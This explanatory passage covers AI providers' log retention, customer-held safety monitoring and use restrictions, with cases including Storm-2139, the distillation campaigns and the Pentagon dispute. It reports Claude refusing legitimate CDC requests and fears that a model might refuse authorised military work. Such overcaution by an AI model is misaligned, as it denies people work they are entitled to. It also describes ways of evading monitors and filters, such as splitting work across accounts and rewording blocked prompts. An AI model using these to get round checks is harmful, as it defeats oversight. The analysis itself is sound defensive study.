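The next dispute was over which chats OpenAI had to hand over. The publishers had asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations but accepted OpenAI's offer of a random sample of 20 million, from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and supply only the relevant chats. It said that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000. The publishers wanted the whole sample, partly because even chats that didn't reproduce their articles could help test OpenAI's fair use defence.

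In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million conversations once it had removed identifying details, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. The lawyers who received the conversations had to follow confidentiality rules. Removing names helps, but people often describe their lives in enough detail that an acquaintance could recognise them.

Most of the 20 million chats were probably ones that users had left in their accounts. Any chat deleted in 2024 would have stayed out of the sample because OpenAI would have erased it long before the order, but a user who deleted one the day after the order could not have counted on its being erased. A court could likewise demand Anthropic's flagged conversations for up to two years, even those from a ZDR customer's account.

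### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

In 2025, Microsoft needed to know what a customer was storing but had promised not to look. On 6 August, the *Guardian*, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic surveillance unit, was using Azure to store recordings of huge numbers of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In May, after an earlier review, the company had said it had found no evidence of its products being used to harm people in Gaza.

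Microsoft kept its promise not to open the customer's files, so the law firm it hired to investigate reviewed Microsoft's own records, including accounts, internal documents, emails and messages. These showed that Israel's defence ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands and some of Microsoft's AI services, which supported parts of the *Guardian*'s report. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit in the ministry. Microsoft continued its other work for the ministry, including cybersecurity.

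Smith thanked the *Guardian* and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft couldn't get because of its privacy commitments. The bills showed how much the ministry stored and where. Such records can help confirm a suspicion of misuse, but they are a poor basis for forming one, because a bank that records customer service calls might have a similar bill. Microsoft acted only after people with inside knowledge had spoken to journalists, and according to the *Guardian*, the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere in early August.

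Microsoft shouldn't necessarily have read the files, because a cloud company that opens customers' files whenever it suspects misuse can't credibly promise privacy to a hospital or a newspaper. But a rule against mass surveillance is weak if the company can't detect violations, and Microsoft had few ways to detect this one from its records.

### The customers who pulled back in 2026

Anthropic's 30-day rule overrode some companies' existing ZDR contracts, at least for the newest models. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5 as a result. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on puzzles it keeps secret, didn't run its verified tests of Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the questions. In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that customers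 used to ZDR would dislike the rule and that it might lose some business to competitors without one.

In September, the dispute reached very large companies, as The Information described in *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model Use*. According to Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026), Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks and used its own Nemotron models for internal work. The consulting firm Booz Allen barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work. Palantir, a data analysis company, wanted an irrevocable ZDR guarantee before it would offer Anthropic's models through its software.

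The account comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter, and none of the companies immediately replied to Reuters. Nvidia and Microsoft also had commercial interests in the outcome, since Nvidia makes competing models and Microsoft was using the worries to sell isolated cloud environments and its own AI.

These customers' main fear was that an AI company would learn from their intellectual property. OpenAI faced a claim that it might have trained on users' data to help solve a mathematics problem, but Reuters gives no evidence for it. Both companies say they don't train on business customers' data unless the customer opts in, but they collect anonymised metadata to improve their products. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* states that Anthropic has never trained on such data without explicit permission. Anthropic says it introduced retention because serious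 misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, and because thieves sometimes use a customer's stolen credentials.

No public evidence shows that either company broke its promise about training, but outsiders can't verify that they kept it. The customers had more reason to worry about retention, because Anthropic changed its terms in June and both companies' current rules let them withdraw ZDR. Palantir therefore had good reason to ask for a guarantee that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

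### Letting the customer hold the logs

Both companies responded with designs in which the customer keeps the records and the AI company's software searches them. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing. Suppose the clinic adopted it:

1. The clinic's prompts and answers go into storage that the clinic controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that uses its own storage, with encryption keys held by the customer.
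2. OpenAI's software reads related requests together and looks for patterns of misuse.
3. If it finds one, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the alert. The clinic receives the full alert.
4. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The clinic can appeal, and can choose to show OpenAI the relevant text.

Under OpenAI's current rules, this arrangement is a form of zero data retention (ZDR). That name can now mislead, because the prompts still exist and an intruder in the clinic's cloud account could steal them.

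Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards work similarly. The customer can keep the logs in its own Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud account under its own keys, and Anthropic's software checks a rolling window of traffic. Alerts go to the customer, whose own staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Anthropic says it designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as globally important. The system is free, but customers pay their cloud company for storage. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with ZDR for their own internal applications, though Anthropic can withdraw this arrangement.

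DeepLearning.AI's article points out that a company's systems can still access data that is kept from its employees, since the software has to decrypt a prompt to check it. When the two plans became public, neither company had explained how its software would decrypt and check prompts, or published an independent audit. Neither had addressed whether a court could obtain logs on a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the AI company.

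The designs also assume that the customer is honest. That assumption works well for a bank worried about a rogue employee or a stolen password. If the customer's own management is behind the misuse, Anthropic's alerts go to the people responsible, who also control the evidence. OpenAI would at least learn the category of the alert and could close the account. An attacker who splits the work between two customers' accounts leaves half the traces in each customer's cloud, and neither announcement explains whether the software may combine them.

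### Other compromises, and what they miss

A provider that wants no logs can rely on classifiers that check each request without storing it. Of the methods already in wide use, this protects privacy best, and it can stop a plainly dangerous request before the model answers. But it misses patterns like the 300 variations, and a provider that discovers a new kind of attack can't check whether anyone has already used it.

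Storing only flagged items gives reviewers something to examine, but most of it is likely to come from innocent people. Suppose one request in 100,000 is serious misuse, and a classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless requests. Out of 10 million requests, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so over 99% of the stored text is harmless and could easily include a letter about a patient's overdose. The provider also keeps nothing from the ten harmful requests the classifier missed, so it can't learn from those mistakes.

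Another method is to look only at aggregates. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system in which a model summarises conversations, groups similar ones and shows analysts a description of each group that contains enough different users. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts producing search engine spam, whose individual conversations looked unremarkable. The minimum group size protects people with unusual problems, but it also hides an attacker who works alone. Clio reduces what staff see, but it still has to process private conversations.

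A TEE could run the classifier next to the model and release only its verdict. Attestation would show customers which classifier was checking their prompts, which would answer much of DeepLearning.AI's objection. But the verdicts carry information, much as the bill does in Lampson's account of leaks. Twenty yes-or-no verdicts can distinguish about a million possibilities (2²⁰), so a provider that could freely change the questions might learn a great deal about a prompt without reading it. Customers would therefore have to inspect each new version of the classifier, but publishing it for inspection would also let attackers test ways to evade it.

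A monitor that looks for patterns across requests also has to keep records of earlier ones. The TEE would have to store those records, encrypted, outside itself between requests, and whoever ran that storage could return an old copy. Unless the monitor could detect that the copy was out of date, it would miss the most recent requests.

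## Use restrictions under stolen accounts and government contracts

A provider that finds misuse in its records still has to stop it, but can act only on the parts of the service it controls. When a cloud provider resells another company's model, one company trained the model and the other holds the customer's account, so neither can enforce all the rules alone.

### Who enforces which limit

A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests. Whoever sells access can add limits around the model, such as checking customers' identities, capping each account's requests, or filtering prompts and answers. Contracts have to cover uses that software can't recognise. A request to match names with phone numbers looks much the same whether it comes from a hospital or an agency tracking dissidents.

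| Limit | Kind | Who controls it when a cloud resells the model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Technical | The developer |
| Identity and eligibility checks | Technical | The cloud |
| Regional blocks | Technical | The developer decides where to sell, and the cloud applies the rule to its customers |
| Rate limits | Technical | The cloud |
| Filters on prompts and answers | Technical | Either company, or both |
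| Account bans | Technical | The cloud |
| Rules of use | A promise by the customer | Each company writes its own |

In a lawsuit over stolen accounts, Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, described how the two companies divided the safety work. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), OpenAI removed the most explicit pictures from the training data of its image generator, DALL·E, and took steps to stop it from producing realistic faces of real people. Microsoft decided which customers could use the Azure version and made them accept a code of conduct. Its own classifiers checked prompts and results for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rated each for severity. If Microsoft confirmed repeated abuse, it emailed the customer, usually allowed time to explain or fix the problem, and could then suspend the account.

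Customers can weaken some of these limits. By default, Azure's software holds back each piece of a streamed answer until the filter has checked it. A customer who wants faster answers can choose to receive the text immediately and get any warning afterwards, but a user may then read harmful text before the warning arrives. Only customers Microsoft has approved can take full control of the filters.

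People who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud have an account with Amazon or Google. Anthropic trains the model and can set conditions for its sale, but the cloud provider knows who the customer is, takes the payment and can close the account. If Anthropic bans a customer from its own service, that customer may still have access through a cloud provider unless the two companies share information about the customer.

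### Storm-2139

In July 2024, Microsoft's AI incident team learned that somebody was using a customer's stolen access key to make sexualised images of celebrities. The team revoked the key, but Microsoft soon found more stolen keys on an anonymous message board.

An Azure key is a string of 52 random letters and digits. It is too long to guess, but Azure treats anyone who sends a valid key as the customer it belongs to. The victims had left their keys exposed on a public platform, as developers sometimes do when they publish code with a key still in it. Microsoft advised customers to use identity-based logins for finished products, but keys were the default for most Azure services.

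Microsoft named the network behind the thefts Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), some members wrote the tools, others adapted them and sold access at different prices, and the buyers used them to make images. Buyers didn't need an Azure account or much technical skill. Microsoft's filters rejected some requests, but buyers shared ways to reword them and produced thousands of harmful images. Microsoft later strengthened the filters against these methods.

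The eligibility check failed because Microsoft had checked its customers, but other people were using their keys. If the clinic's developer had published its key by mistake, the images would have appeared in the clinic's usage records, and Microsoft's first warning email would have gone to the clinic. Securing Azure alone wouldn't have ended the trade, because according to the complaint, one version of the tools used what appeared to be stolen Google keys, and others worked with several companies' AI services.

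Revoking keys one at a time didn't stop people who could find more, so Microsoft pursued the sellers. In December 2024 it sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia, and the court let it seize a website the operation relied on. After the court unsealed the case in January, members of the operation began to blame each other. Some sent tips to Microsoft's lawyers, while others posted the lawyers' personal details online.

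In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal cases. Content Credentials, a label that Microsoft attaches to AI images, helped investigators trace many of the pictures to the company's service.

Almost everything public about the case comes from Microsoft, and its claims about the defendants are allegations. The company said it had blocked the activity, but in May 2025 it was still monitoring the network and expected to identify more defendants. The lawsuit disrupted the business more than revoking keys had, but it took about five months to file, and an American civil judgment may have little effect on someone in Iran.

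### Copying Claude through 24,000 accounts

Storm-2139 used real customers' accounts, but in a larger case, resellers opened false ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI labs of training their own models on Claude's answers. Training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers is called distillation. Developers routinely do it with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid customers from copying Claude this way. Anthropic also doesn't sell Claude in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

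| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and censorship-safe replies to political questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, programming, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and tool use |

Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, an average of roughly 670 per account. A busy developer could send that many. The labs bought access from commercial resellers, who spread requests across Anthropic's own service and the cloud platforms that also offer Claude. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the reseller replaced it.

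Rate limits do little against a network of this size. If 20,000 accounts each send 100 requests a day, they reach 16 million in eight days. Filters don't help much either, because the individual prompts were harmless. In an example Anthropic gives, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. A company could have good reasons to send that prompt.

Anthropic detected the campaigns by connecting accounts that looked separate. It compared network addresses and metadata (information about a request other than its text). DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Metadata from Moonshot's campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic linked another campaign to MiniMax partly by comparing its timing with the lab's published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the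 same people on their own platforms.

Hundreds of coordinated accounts stood out because they were sending variations of one prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Repetition alone would have been weak evidence, since the clinic's app and any popular product built on Claude also send the same instructions thousands of times. Anthropic needed records from many customers at once to see this pattern, and those records are harder to collect when customers have zero data retention or use Claude through a cloud platform.

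Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This strongly suggests that the operators wanted the newest model's abilities, and it shows that they could still reach a new product on its first day.

Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, but outsiders can't check the attributions because its post doesn't include the underlying data. The company also had an interest in the conclusion, because it supports limits on chip exports to China and cited the campaigns to argue for them. It warned that copied models would probably lack Claude's safeguards, which may be true for the most dangerous subjects. But the original DeepSeek model refused most harmful prompts in Prime Intellect's tests, so the labs evidently train some refusals of their own.

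In response, Anthropic built new detection software, shared technical evidence with other labs and cloud companies, and tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which the resellers had exploited most. It is also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models, and intends to do so without affecting legitimate customers. But if its software mistook a legitimate customer for someone copying the model, that customer could get worse answers than it had paid for and would have trouble proving it.

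### The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses

Unlike the thieves and copiers, who had no right to the access they used, the US military was a paying customer. It wanted Anthropic to remove its restrictions openly, by changing the contract.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partners. The rules for this version were looser than the commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

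These two limits were promises by the customer. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't directly see how the military used the model. The commercial version of Claude has software that looks for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

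In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that a private company should have no veto over lawful military operations.

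On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

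Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal supply chain risk designation followed in letters dated 3 March. It was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The Pentagon had based the designation on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

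### Is a vendor's control over its model a risk?

The government's central argument applies to any advanced AI model. A buyer can't predict everything a model will do by reading its weights, so the buyer has to trust the company that trains the model and supplies new versions.

Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, made the first version of this argument in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic answered with evidence that the government didn't rebut. Once a model is on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't reach it, change it or switch it off, and the model doesn't change on its own. To update it, Anthropic has to supply a new model, which the cloud companies and the Pentagon test before approving.

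The government then shifted its argument from live interference to future versions of Claude, which it said Anthropic might secretly train to follow the company's own moral views. It also cited two incidents as reasons for distrust. In the first, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon call them for permission whenever it needed an exception to the two limits. In the second, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin noted that the company had done nothing to stop that use, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

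On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished it for its speech, denied it due process and misapplied the law on supply-chain risks. She reasoned that many technology suppliers could hide something in an update, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than similar models. Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and publicly defended its terms, which gave no reason to expect sabotage. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin also struck down the wider bans, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

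The federal appeals court in Washington, which was reviewing the designation under the other law, had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation because it didn't want to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government unhappy with the model could simply not buy it.

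On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). He added that an overly restricted model could shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

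Both rulings can stand because they concern separate designations. The Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the ban on all business with military contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

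The Pentagon's technical concern is reasonable. Prime Intellect's altered model scored as well as the original on ordinary benchmarks, so tests before deployment could also miss a fault that only particular requests trigger. Attestation could confirm that the approved model was still running, but not whether the developer had left something harmful in it.

But this problem applies to every supplier, and a supplier that planned sabotage would have little reason to announce its objections during contract talks. The concern better supports testing all models thoroughly and keeping a second supplier ready than excluding one company. The Pentagon could also keep using a version it had already tested, as long as that version met its needs.

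An accidental refusal seems more likely than sabotage. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which needed to ask about subjects that most customers don't. Lin found no sign of malice or negligence, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A similar refusal could do serious harm in a military operation. But that risk depends on how the developer trained and tested the model, and a vendor that accepted every contract term could make the same mistake.

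### Could the promises have been technical?

The technical limits failed against thieves and copiers where they checked one account or one request at a time. Anthropic's two limits on military use were only promises. The company kept them in its terms, and the government responded with measures that, Anthropic told the California court, could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they took full effect. The limits never applied to other companies' models, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised its concerns. The Pentagon can therefore replace Claude with a model whose seller doesn't ask for such limits.

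If Anthropic had trained Claude Gov to refuse the prohibited work, the model would have needed to recognise that work from individual requests. This would have been difficult because an analyst studying American phone records may ask the same questions as one studying foreign records. The model would also have made mistakes, as the commercial version did at the health agency.

The appeals ruling adds a legal risk to building use restrictions into a model. The majority upheld the designation because it thought Anthropic might build its restrictions into Claude, although nobody had shown that it had. A vendor that did so would give the Pentagon a much stronger reason to exclude it, but a vendor that relies on a contract can't see whether the military is following it.
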